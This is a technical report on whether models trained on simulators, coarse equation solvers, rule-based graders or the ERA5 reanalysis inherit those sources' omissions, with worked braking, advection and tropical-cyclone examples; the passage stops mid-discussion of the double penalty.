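# Whether models trained on simulators and rule-based graders inherit what those sources leave out

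## What it means to inherit an omission

Many learned models get their training targets from another program instead of from the world. A neural network can learn to reproduce the output of a weather model, a quantum chemistry code or a handwritten chess evaluator, and a language model can learn to assign the same marks as a fixed checking program. Developers usually do this because the program can label millions of cases that would be too expensive to measure or have an expert judge. The learned copy also often runs faster than the original.

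In this report, the teacher is the program that supplies the training targets, and the student is the flexible model that learns to reproduce them. This training is called distillation, and a student that replaces a simulator is called an emulator. The alternative is to train on direct measurements, which are targets that come from observing the world or from an expert's judgement of the case itself.

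Every simulator or grader used to train a model leaves something out. A simulator may have no term for rain, and a program that marks mathematics may check only the final answer and not the reasoning. The missing thing is an omission if it affects the true answer, and a model inherits the omission if it ends up with the same gap. In the simplest setting the model always does, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. Real cases differ from that setting in several ways, only some of which help the model.

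### The best student of a fixed teacher

Models with numerical outputs usually learn by minimising squared error, the average squared gap between output and target. Fix an input x, and suppose the target Y varies from case to case even when x stays the same. If the model outputs a, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (a − m(x))², where m(x) = E[Y | x].

The variance term does not depend on a, and the other term is zero only when a equals m(x). So the best model of measurements is the average of Y given the inputs. *Parametrizing the Detector Response with Neural Networks* (2019) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, and adds that a network minimising absolute error learns the median instead.

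A deterministic teacher g returns the same target g(x) every time it receives x, so the variance is zero, the average is g(x), and the best student is g itself, with zero training error. The targets don't show where g differs from the truth, so neither more labels from the same teacher nor a larger network will move the student towards m.

The difference d(x) = g(x) − m(x) is the discrepancy. A student that matches its teacher perfectly has an expected squared error against the world equal to the average variance of Y plus the average of d². The idea comes from statistics. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* corrects a simulator's predictions for the inadequacy that remains even at its best-fitting parameters. Later definitions mostly follow theirs, with the opposite sign from d. For example, *Definition of Term*, in the documentation for the emulator software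 package mogp-emulator, defines discrepancy as reality minus the simulator's output at the best input. The definition here is a little broader because it uses whatever settings the teacher had when it produced the student's labels, well tuned or not.

The argument assumes that teacher and student receive the same inputs. Giving the student extra inputs doesn't change the result. If g depends only on speed, its average given speed and weather is still g, so a student with a weather sensor learns to ignore the sensor. A student with fewer inputs than its teacher learns the teacher's average output over the inputs it lacks.

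### A braking simulator without rain

A simulator might compute a car's braking distance with the textbook formula v²/(2μ × 9.81), where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and 9.81 is the acceleration of gravity in m/s². If its programmers fix μ at 0.7 and include no input for the weather, it returns 29 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on wet and dry roads alike, and so does a model trained on its outputs.

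The inputs and the loss limit how much real measurements help. A model trained on measured stops, with the weather recorded, learns 29 m for dry roads and 51 m for wet ones if the wet road has μ = 0.4. The discrepancy is then zero on dry roads and about −22 m on wet ones. If nobody recorded the weather and a fifth of the stops were wet, the model would learn the average, 0.8 × 29.1 + 0.2 × 51.0, or about 33.5 m. That is roughly 4 m too long for every dry stop and 17 m too short for every wet one. Under absolute error it would learn the median instead. The median stop is dry, so a model trained entirely on real stops would return 29 m, the same as a model trained on the simulator.

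The figures are illustrative, and the wet-road one is severe. Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* reports trials in which professional drivers stopped two fairly new cars on new summer tyres. Average deceleration was 8.1 to 8.6 m/s² on dry road and 7.2 to 8.5 m/s² on wet. From 20 m/s, those rates give braking distances of 23 to 25 m dry and 24 to 28 m wet. So with good tyres, leaving out rain makes the braking distance a few metres too short. In other cases the error depends on the tyres and road surface, and the simulator has no input for those either.

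Retuning the simulator does not repair the omission. Fitting μ to the mixed stops gives about 0.61, which reproduces the 33.5 m average but matches the friction of neither road. A student trained on the retuned simulator still gives one distance for both kinds of weather. The slides for the talk *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) make the general point that calibrating a wrong model yields wrong parameter values, and more data only increases the analyst's confidence in them.

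### What a teacher can leave out

Five kinds of omission recur in the cases that follow.

- A missing input is a fact about the case that the teacher never receives, such as the wet road. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, describe a driving simulator that models how pedestrians move but has no faces or gestures, which might show that someone is about to step out.
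- A missing mechanism is a process for which the teacher has no equation, even if it receives the relevant inputs. Brakes lose force as they heat up, and a formula with constant friction cannot reproduce that, whatever record of earlier stops it receives.
- Coarse resolution means that the teacher computes on a grid or a time step too wide to show something. A simulator that advances in half-second steps moves a car at 20 m/s ten metres at a time. In weather models, convection falls between the grid points.
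- A missing scoring criterion is the equivalent in a rule-based grader, a fixed program that scores answers, texts or actions by explicit rules. If it marks emergency stops by distance alone, a car that stops short while spinning gets full marks.
- Missing coverage means that the teacher supplied no targets for some cases. According to a survey of robot learning, *Physical AI* (2026), video models trained on demonstrations rarely see a failure or an unusual contact, so they tend to predict that actions succeed.

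Missing coverage differs from the other omissions because it leaves the student with no targets to learn from. In the wet road example, the student learns a definite wrong target. Without targets, the algebra above doesn't determine the output, which depends instead on the student's inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training to favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

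A wrong constant is a simpler fault than an omission. Linial and colleagues introduced one on purpose, doubling gravity from 9.81 to 19.6 in a simulated running robot. A model trained on that simulator would learn the error just as it would learn an omission, but nothing is missing from the simulator, and an engineer who finds the wrong number can correct it. In practice, the two faults can be hard to distinguish. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) splits a simulator's total error into structural, parametric and numerical parts and warns that these often cannot be separated using data. The retuned μ of 0.61 is a small example, since it makes a missing input look like a parameter.

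Distillation makes omissions harder to diagnose. An error in a handwritten physics engine usually traces back to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, as *Physical AI* notes, whereas an error in a learned model is spread over its weights. An engineer can read a simulator's source code and see that it contains no rain, but can't find that omission by reading the student model's weights.

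### Errors that average away

Teachers also make intermittent errors. Suppose a solver fails to converge on one run in fifty and returns a distance 20 m too long, and nothing in the input marks the bad runs. Under squared error, the student's best output is the average label, which is 0.4 m above the solver's usual answer. The student therefore learns an error of roughly the intermittent error's frequency times its size, and makes it on all inputs that look alike. Errors that fall equally above and below the correct answer cancel. *Noise2Noise* (2018), a paper on image restoration without clean images, derives that for targets with zero-mean noise, the expected error of the fitted average goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

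A student model cannot average away the error caused by an omission. The simulator returns 29 m for every wet stop at 20 m/s, so the labels do not scatter around the true 51 m. Smyl observes that simulator error in general tends to be structured, whereas measurement error is often close to random. Particle physicists have long separated statistical uncertainty, which comes from finite data, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge of how the data arose. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Quantification in AI for HEP*, Chen, Dey and colleagues (2022) class the gap between simulated training data and observed data as systematic and warn that it can bias physics results.

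An experiment on brain scans shows the contrast between random and consistent errors. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks to outline tumours after damaging the training outlines in controlled ways, and scored them by their overlap with the correct outlines. Mild random warping had no measurable effect, and unrealistically large warping lowered the score by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by the same five pixels lowered it by about 10%. A thirty-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the four methods, and by 27% for the fourth, which also learned to translate between healthy and diseased images. Cutting a random piece out of each tumour, ranging from almost nothing to a large part, did no harm, but always cutting away the left side lowered the score by 5% to 8%.

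That experiment carries over only partly to real teachers, because the program drew a new random warp each time it loaded an outline. The networks therefore saw many versions of the same error, whereas a real teacher usually labels each case once. When Vorontsov and Kadoury instead mismatched some outlines and images once and kept those mismatches throughout training, performance fell further than if they had discarded those cases. Random errors average out when the student sees many comparable cases and does not memorise each one.

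The frequency of the error also has to be unrelated to the student's inputs. If the solver fails mostly above 30 m/s, the student can learn that pattern and will reproduce the error where it is common. The loss function matters too. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) shows that, for classifiers, minimising squared error tolerates only uniform label noise, while minimising the number of mistakes tolerates considerably more.

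### How a student can depart from its teacher

The most direct way to correct an omission is to add a second source of data. Suppose one in ten labels for wet stops comes from a test track and the rest from the simulator, and the model can't tell them apart. Its best output is the weighted average, 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 51, or about 31 m. This small improvement suggests that how the measurements are used in training matters as much as whether they are included. Averaging can also reduce unpredictable errors, but it doesn't add the missing effect of rain.

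A student may also simply fail to fit its teacher, because it is too small or because training stopped early. Such misfit has no general tendency to point at the truth. Under certain conditions, however, it must. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that picks the closest match to its teacher from a convex set of functions, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. If the truth belongs to the set, then, with every term an average squared difference,

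student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit between student and teacher.

The student is the projection of the teacher onto the set, and the inequality is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

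This guarantee doesn't help with the missing rain. A student flexible enough to represent the true distances, with a different curve for each kind of weather, can usually also represent the same curve for both. It can therefore match the simulator exactly, which makes the misfit zero and the guaranteed gain zero as well.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows how the error a student inherits from its teacher depends on the student. For a student that projects onto a fixed space of functions, the paper splits the teacher's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part it cannot, which it filters out. The student's total error is the inherited part plus whatever portion of the truth lies outside its space. In one example, the teachers have the same average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in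 the other, depending only on the direction of the large error. Similarly, if a simulator rounds distances to the nearest 5 m, a student confined to smooth curves will smooth the steps away, but if the simulator leaves out rain, its output is still a smooth curve and the student inherits the error. The formula is exact only for a learner that is linear in its labels, which a fully trained neural network is not, so it serves as a guide for the cases ahead.

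Inductive bias can help a student when the student's design rules out some of the teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies this effect in ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. When the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher fits noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can do better. An ordinary ridge student never outperforms a teacher whose penalty is already at or above the optimum, but a student whose penalty has a shape better suited to the task can outperform even a well-tuned teacher.

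Students do not always inherit systematic error, then. For a related class of models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student can improve on its teacher even when bias dominates the teacher's error. The student's error can even shrink at the best possible rate as data increases while the teacher's error does not shrink at all. In that work, though, the teacher is a fitted model, and its bias comes from the way it fits. A simulator with no input for rain poses a harder problem, because its labels contain no information about rain for the student to recover.

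Knowledge from pretraining is the remaining route. Charikar and colleagues recount the experiment that prompted most of this theory, in which GPT-2 labeled data for the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4, the student, outperformed its teacher without seeing a true label during that training, though it did worse than when trained on true labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student is already right about some things the teacher gets wrong.

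Whether knowledge from pretraining survives distillation depends on what the labels contain. In Moniri and Hassani's third model, the student learns an easy, task-specific part of the answer from its teacher and keeps a hard part that it already had from pretraining, though their analysis covers only a single step of gradient descent. If the simulator's labels covered only dry roads, a language model trained on a lot of text about slippery roads might well still give longer stopping distances for wet ones. But if thousands of labels pair the word "wet" with 29 m, continued training pushes the model's answer towards 29 m.

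### Four comparisons

Distinguishing inheritance from these departures ideally takes four numbers for each case: the gap between student and teacher, the teacher's error relative to the real world, the student's error relative to the real world, and the error of a similar model trained on measurements. The braking example shows how these numbers relate. The errors below are root-mean-square values for stops at 20 m/s, one in five of them on a wet road, and exclude the scatter between stops on the same road.

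| Model | Dry road | Wet road | Error against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (teacher) | 29 m | 29 m | 9.8 m |
| Student of the simulator | 29 m | 29 m | 9.8 m |
| Trained on measured stops, weather recorded | 29 m | 51 m | 0 m |
| Trained on measured stops, weather not recorded | 33.5 m | 33.5 m | 8.7 m |

The gap between student and teacher is the measure that developers of emulators most often have. Here it is zero, which by itself shows only that the distillation worked. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) reports that its simulator-trained forecasters had errors on held-out simulator data broadly comparable to those of the same kinds of model trained and tested on real data. The paper calls this a sanity check, to run before testing the transfer to reality.

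If the teacher's own error is known, the gap between student and teacher puts bounds on the student's error. Over the same test cases, their root-mean-square errors can differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. If the simulator is 9.8 m off and the student stays within 1 m of it, the student is between 8.8 and 10.8 m off, whatever its architecture. A student that is much more accurate than its teacher must therefore differ from it by at least the reduction in error.

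Li and Cai also prove that beating the teacher doesn't imply matching a model trained on true labels, or the reverse. They show that the teacher's outputs alone can't reveal whether training on them raises or lowers error. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, teachers and students, in which this training raises the average squared error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. Only observations of the truth can distinguish the two worlds, and statisticians have methods for estimating a discrepancy from such observations.

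The model trained on measurements shows how much of the student's error was avoidable, provided that it is similar to the student in design, inputs and amount of data. Inputs matter because, as the last row of the table shows, training on real stops without the weather reduces the error only from 9.8 to 8.7 m. By mean absolute error, the model in that row does worse than the simulator's student, at 7.0 m compared with 4.4 m. Neither average shows that the student is right about every dry stop, so errors split by road condition are more informative.

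This last comparison is often missing. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) reports that language models trained only on questions generated from a simulator improved on real olympiad mechanics problems. That is evidence of useful transfer, but the improvement is measured against the same models before that training, and olympiad problems share many of a simulator's idealisations. The paper also warns that such training may carry over modelling assumptions that fail in the real world.

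Measurements can also mislead, as a small example from Linial and colleagues shows. It has two actions and a hidden condition that makes each case easy or hard. The better action succeeds 1/2 of the time in easy cases and 1/4 in hard ones, while the worse action succeeds 1/3 and 1/6 of the time. The person whose choices are recorded uses the better action only in hard cases and the worse one only in easy cases. In the records, the better action therefore succeeds 1/4 of the time and the worse one 1/3. A model trained on these records prefers the worse action, and collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

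## Neural solvers trained on a coarse equation solver

In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) trained small neural networks only on the output of a coarse, inaccurate equation solver. Many of the networks then came closer to an accurate solution than the solver did. This doesn't contradict the algebraic result that the best student of a deterministic teacher is a copy of it. The networks were more accurate on states, or over time spans, that the training loss did not cover. The paper's simplest example can be worked by hand, and it shows which of a teacher's errors a student can correct and why.

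### How a solver makes errors

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity such as temperature or velocity changes over time, given how it varies from place to place. A numerical solver approximates the solution by storing values on a grid of cells and computing the values at each time step from those at the previous step. The finite cells and steps cause discretisation error, a gap between the solver's output and the exact solution. Many solvers also iterate towards an answer within each step, and stopping the iteration early adds further error.

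The advection equation, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0, describes something carried along at constant speed c, such as smoke in a steady wind. The exact solution keeps its shape and moves. Suppose the smoke moves half a cell per time step, which Koehler and Thuerey write as γ₁ = −0.5. An explicit upwind solver sets each cell's new value to half its own old value plus half the old value of its upstream neighbour. An implicit upwind solver uses the neighbour's new value instead:

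new value = 2/3 × own old value + 1/3 × upstream neighbour's new value.

Each new value depends on another new value, so the solver must compute the whole row at once. But it stays stable at time steps that would make the explicit solver diverge. Both solvers blur the smoke as they move it.

### The superiority ratio

Koehler and Thuerey compare student and teacher by running both for t steps from the same starting states and measuring each against a more accurate reference solution:

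ξ(t) = average error of the student after t steps / average error of the solver after t steps.

A ratio below 1 means the student is closer to the reference than the solver that trained it is. This can happen in two ways, called state-space superiority and autoregressive superiority. In state-space superiority, the student is already better after one step, on starting states unlike those in its training data. In autoregressive superiority, the student is no better after one step but becomes better over later steps, as each model's output becomes its next input. Autoregressive superiority can occur even when the training and test states come from the same distribution.

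### Advection by hand

Take the implicit solver as the teacher, and give the student only two coefficients:

new value = θ₀ × own old value + θ₁ × upstream neighbour's old value.

Any pattern on a ring of cells is a sum of waves. One step of either method multiplies each wave by a complex number, whose magnitude gives the change in the wave's height and whose angle gives the distance the wave moves. For a wave with relative mode φ, meaning φ cycles per cell, let z = e^(−2πiφ). The exact solution multiplies the wave by e^(−πiφ), the solver by 1/(1.5 − 0.5z), and the student by θ₀ + θ₁z.

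When the student trains only on waves four cells long, φ = 1/4 and z = −i. The solver's multiplier is then 1/(1.5 + 0.5i) = 0.6 − 0.2i. The student matches it with θ₀ = 0.6 and θ₁ = 0.2, so its training error is zero. The table compares the student's and solver's errors on other waves, measured as distance from the exact multiplier.

| Wave | Exact | Solver | Student | Solver's error | Student's error |
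|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform field (φ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 cells long (φ = 1/10) | 0.95 − 0.31i | 0.85 − 0.23i | 0.76 − 0.12i | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 4 cells long (φ = 1/4, training) | 0.71 − 0.71i | 0.60 − 0.20i | 0.60 − 0.20i | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 cells long (φ = 1/3) | 0.50 − 0.87i | 0.54 − 0.13i | 0.50 − 0.17i | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 cells long (φ = 1/2) | −i | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

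The neural solver inherits all of the coarse solver's error on the training wave. It does slightly better on shorter waves and clearly worse on longer ones.

The reason is that the student can't see all the cells that affect the solver's output. Under the implicit formula, the solver's new value is 2/3 of the cell's own old value, plus 2/9 of its upstream neighbour's, plus 2/27 of the next one's, and so on. On a wave four cells long, the value two cells upstream is the negative of the local value, so the student can make up for the distant cells by lowering its two coefficients, from 0.67 to 0.6 and from 0.22 to 0.2. On a uniform field, the distant cells have the same value as the local one and should add to the total, so the student with the lowered coefficients loses a fifth of the smoke at every step. On a wave two cells long, the lower coefficients also make the output too small, 0.4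 where the solver gives 0.5. But the true wave has moved a quarter of its length while both methods leave it in place, so the student's smaller output happens to give a smaller error.

This is a weak win for the student. Koehler and Thuerey score height and position separately, and on height alone the student does worse than the solver on the two-cell wave, with a ratio of 1.2. On the three-cell wave the gain is partly real, because the student moves the wave by 19 degrees of its cycle and the solver moves it by 14, while the correct shift is 60.

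Training on smoother waves gives a better result. A student fitted to ten-cell waves has θ₀ ≈ 0.54 and θ₁ ≈ 0.39. On five-cell waves, it retains 75% of the height, compared with 70% for the solver. It moves the waves 29 degrees, while the solver moves them 19 and the correct shift is 36. The student's error is 0.27 and the solver's is 0.38. The solver is most accurate on long waves, so its labels there are close to the equation's true solution, and the student's short formula applies that behaviour to waves where the solver is poor. Even this student loses about 7% of a uniform field per step.

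The student's form matters as much as the choice of waves. If the teacher is the explicit solver, whose formula has the same two terms as the student's, the student recovers the solver's coefficients exactly and the ratio is 1 on every wave.

More labels from the teacher can also remove the advantage. Koehler and Thuerey trained the two-coefficient student on mixtures of waves and tested it on mode 5, the wave that fits five times around the ring. The student had a ratio of 0.57 when trained on mode 1 alone, 0.72 with modes 1 to 4, 1.00 with modes 1 to 7, and 2.30 with modes 1 to 20. They also prove that when the training data contain a single wave, replacing the labels with a penalty for violating the solver's own discretised equation makes no difference, because the same coefficients minimise the penalty.

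### An unfinished solver

The repair is easier to see with the Poisson equation, which has no time steps and gives, for example, the electric potential around a set of charges. Koehler and Thuerey's teacher is an iterative solver that stops before it converges. After q iterations, it has reached a fraction 1 − cos^q(2πφ) of the converged answer for each wave, so long waves converge slowly. The student is the formula for the converged answer multiplied by one free coefficient.

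With ten iterations, the solver reaches 97% of the answer on eight-cell waves but only 39% on twenty-cell waves. A student fitted to the eight-cell waves learns a coefficient of 0.97 and applies it to every wave, so it also reaches 97% on the twenty-cell waves. This time the student is more accurate than the solver on waves longer than those it trained on, because the solver's error is largest on those waves.

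The repair needed labels from a region where the teacher was nearly right and a formula that extends those labels correctly. The researchers supplied the formula, which they took from the equation.

### Neural networks on the advection equation

Practical emulators are neural networks, which have a much less specific form. Koehler and Thuerey tested several designs with roughly 30,000 parameters each on a ring of 100 cells. A convolutional network computes each new value from nearby cells, a Fourier neural operator applies learned multipliers to the longest waves, and a transformer can use every cell to compute each new value. They trained each network on 300 single solver steps that started from the longest wave at random heights and positions, then ran it for 50 steps.

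When the test used the same kind of wave, nearly all the designs fell below a ratio of 1 after some steps, both against the implicit solver at a speed of three cells per step and against the more accurate explicit solver at 0.9 cells per step. The hand calculation does not explain this, because a linear student that matches the solver on one wave matches it at every later step. One possible reason is that the solver changes the states as it runs. At three cells per step, the implicit solver shrinks the longest wave by about 2.3% per step, leaving about 31% of its height after 50 steps. A nonlinear network need not shrink low waves at the same rate as high ones, so its errors can build up differently. Koehler and Thuerey measured this advantage but did not derive it.

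Extending to new waves was harder. After training on the longest wave and testing on mixtures of the five longest, only the convolutional network generalised as well as the linear student had. The amount each network could see made a large difference:

- Convolutional networks with a reach of four cells had a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps, compared with 0.82 for a reach of eleven. With a reach of one cell the ratio was 3.6, which is unsurprising when the wave moves three cells per step.
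- Fourier neural operators with two active waves reached 0.59, compared with 0.88 for twelve. With one active wave the ratio was 6.35.

Koehler and Thuerey conclude that a student does best with enough capacity to learn the physics but little left over to learn the solver's errors. The trend is not entirely regular, since eight active waves (0.78) did better than four (0.90). Apart from the two that were too restricted to learn the task, all the networks had a ratio of about 1.0 on the first step. By the paper's definition, their advantage therefore develops over repeated steps and is not state-space superiority.

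### The Burgers equation

In the Burgers equation, the flow carries its own velocity. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, so a smooth wave steepens into a shock, a nearly vertical front. An implicit solver has to solve a nonlinear problem at every step, because the velocity that carries the fluid is also the unknown. It can do this by Picard iteration, which guesses the carrying velocity, solves for the new velocity, and uses the result as the next guess.

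The teacher in this experiment did one iteration per step. In effect, it used the old velocity throughout, so it moved shocks at the wrong speed. The reference was the same solver on the same 60-cell grid, iterated until it converged. The networks trained on 500 examples of the first time step, when the waves were still smooth, and then ran for 20 steps, during which the shock formed. The ratios are medians over 30 training runs.

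| Network | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The dilated ResNet and the UNet are convolutional networks that also take in more distant cells. All five networks have the same error as the solver on the first step, which is the step they were trained for. By step 10, the dilated ResNet's error is about a third lower than the solver's. The UNet and the Fourier neural operator are more accurate than the solver for a few steps and then become less accurate, while the transformer is never more accurate. These results contradict the statement in Köhler's doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*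 (2026), that every architecture tested achieved autoregressive superiority.

The Burgers result probably mixes the two forms of superiority. The starting states come from the training distribution, but the training data contain no shocks, and the solver's one-step error peaks just as shocks form. The networks learned from the solver where it was fairly accurate and then ran where it was not, much like the linear student fitted to smooth waves. Koehler and Thuerey offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, adding the solver's own shocks to the training data would probably shrink the networks' advantage, as adding shorter waves did for the linear student.

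A more accurate teacher also leaves the student less room for improvement. When the teacher did two iterations per step, the UNet's best ratio was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for one iteration. With three or four iterations, the ratio never fell below 1, and by step 8 it had reached 1.47 and 1.84 respectively. Some of that rise occurs because the teacher's error, the denominator, shrinks while the network still has errors of its own. Köhler puts the typical limit for such emulators at about 1% normalised error, whereas a well-configured solver can converge to machine precision. A student is therefore most likely to beat a teacher whose error is much larger than the student's own fitting error.

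### Numerical error and missing physics

In all of these experiments, the solver and the reference approximate the same equation. Koehler and Thuerey set the test up that way, so their ratio measures only how well a student corrects numerical error. Köhler's thesis distinguishes discretisation error in the solver, modelling error in the equation, and approximation error in the network. A fully converged solver can still be solving the wrong equation, and none of the experiments uses an equation with a missing term. If a student reproduced a real effect that the equation lacked, the ratio would count it as an error, because the reference lacks the effect too.

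The hand-worked student could appear to have learned an effect that the solver leaves out. Suppose the smoke also breaks down in sunlight and loses 20% of its mass per step, while the solver has no term for decay. On a uniform field, the solver keeps 100% of the smoke at each step and the student keeps 80%, which is exactly right. But the student's coefficients came from the solver's labels, which would be the same whether or not the smoke decayed. The student's numerical error happens to equal the loss from decay, so for smoke that doesn't decay, the same student is 20% off at every step.

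A student corrects its solver's errors by using information it has. The early-stopping Poisson solver was nearly right on short waves, and the implicit advection solver was nearly right on long ones, so part of the labels reflected the equation and the student could extend that part. If the solver omits a term, the term's effect is absent from all the labels, so the student has no accurate part to extend. Adding an adjustable decay rate to the solver's own formula would not help, because the student would learn to ignore it, like the weather sensor in the braking example.

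Processes smaller than a grid cell are a less obvious case, because the equation may include them even when the solver's output does not. These experiments do not test whether students can recover such processes, because the advection tests used only waves that the grid could represent and the Burgers reference ran on the teacher's own grid. They show only that students can correct how a solver moves patterns it can already represent.

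Models often learn numerical errors from their training data. Koehler and Thuerey cite a contrasting study, *What You See Is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024), which found that neural models can learn the structural errors in simulation data and may generalise less well as a result.

The errors a test can reveal therefore depend on its reference data. If those data come from the teacher, the test counts any correction the student makes to the teacher's errors as a mistake. The project page for *Neural Emulator Superiority* recommends using high-fidelity simulations or experimental data as the ground truth for benchmarks. A high-fidelity simulation of the same equation would reveal that the two-coefficient student loses a fifth of a uniform field at each step, but only measurements of the smoke could show whether some of it really decays.

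## Weather models trained on a physics-based reconstruction

Almost all AI weather models learn from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces this reconstruction, known as a reanalysis, by blending observations with forecasts from a physics model. Unlike the equation solvers in the previous section, ERA5 therefore contains a great deal of measurement, but it still has errors, and the models trained on it don't reproduce them all equally. ERA5 makes tropical cyclones too weak, and so do the models. It also makes some mornings in Ethiopia several degrees too warm, but that error hardly appears in the forecasts of the one model that researchers have checked.

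### How ERA5 is made

Weather observations are scattered, and a forecast model needs a value at every point of its grid. In its ERA5 reconstruction, ECMWF fills the gaps with its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A short forecast from the previous state supplies a first guess, known as the background. A program then adjusts this guess to fit the observations from a 12-hour window, and the adjusted state starts the next forecast. The number of observations grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to 24 million a day by 2019 (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*). Where stations are few, ERA5 depends more on the physics model. Its grid spacing is 31 km, but it properly represents only features at least roughly 250 km across.

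ERA5 is attractive for machine learning because it has no gaps. It provides many variables at every grid point and every hour for decades, under an open licence, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this availability made the rapid progress of AI forecasting possible. ECMWF is producing a successor, ERA6, but expects the first data only towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

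A typical model receives the state of the atmosphere at one or two times and learns to predict the state that the ERA5 reconstruction gives for six hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses its own output as the next input. The target contains information that isn't in the model's input, because ERA5's state at noon, for example, reflects observations made after the forecast's starting time. The same input can therefore have different targets, and training to minimise squared error pushes the model towards their average. This affects its forecasts of both cyclones and morning weather in Ethiopia.

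### Cyclones that are too weak

The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone blow in a narrow ring, typically about 40 km from its centre, and a 31 km grid is too coarse to represent that ring accurately. The usual reference for real storms is the best track, an estimate of each storm's position and strength that forecasting agencies compile afterwards from the available observations. *Evaluation on the applicability of ERA5 reanalysis dataset to tropical cyclones* compared ERA5 with the Chinese best tracks of 16 storms that affected Shanghai between 2007 and 2019. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so a positive pressure error means the storm in ERA5 is too weak.

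| Storm class | Median error in maximum wind | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm | −3.7 m/s | +2.2 hPa |
| Strong tropical storm | −6.5 m/s | +5.6 hPa |
| Typhoon | −11.4 m/s | +8.1 hPa |
| Strong typhoon | −21.7 m/s | +28.2 hPa |
| Super typhoon | −32.2 m/s | +48.7 hPa |

ERA5's median error in storm position falls from 68 km for tropical storms to 18 km for super typhoons, but its error in storm strength is largest for super typhoons.

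The grid is probably not the only reason. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, cite earlier work in which reanalyses underestimated cyclones by more than their resolution would explain. They also point out that ERA5 gives the average wind over a grid cell at one instant, while the best track gives the highest one-minute wind at a point.

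Models trained on ERA5 have the same strengths and weaknesses as ERA5 itself. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested four of them: two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They scored more than 1,200 forecasts of northern-hemisphere storms from 2023 against best tracks. All but the older FourCastNet predicted the storms' paths about as well as the best physics models. But the average error in maximum wind grew quickly and levelled off at about 40 knots (21 m/s) after three days. The average bias was nearly as large, which means almost every forecast was too weak. Even after a standard correction for the initial error, the models predicted intensity less accurately than a simple statistical baseline that uses no weather model.

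### How much of the weakness comes from ERA5

ERA5 can't explain the whole error. DeMaria and colleagues note that ECMWF's operational physics model starts its forecasts with winds about 20 knots too weak, and that the AI models' bias passed this within 12 hours and kept growing. These figures don't show that half of the 40-knot error comes from the training data. The physics model's grid, at about 9 km, is finer than ERA5's, so ERA5's own bias is probably larger than 20 knots, and there is no reason to expect the two causes to simply add up.

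The other cause is the loss function, squared error. Suppose a 60-knot storm is equally likely to be at either of two places in six hours. A forecast that puts the whole storm at one of them is perfect half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 60 knots at both places, so its expected squared error is ½ × (60² + 60²) = 3,600. A forecast of 30 knots at both places has an error of 30² + 30² = 1,800 every time. The blurred forecast scores better, even though it describes a storm that never occurs. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it occurred. A model trained with this loss on perfect measurements would have the same problem.

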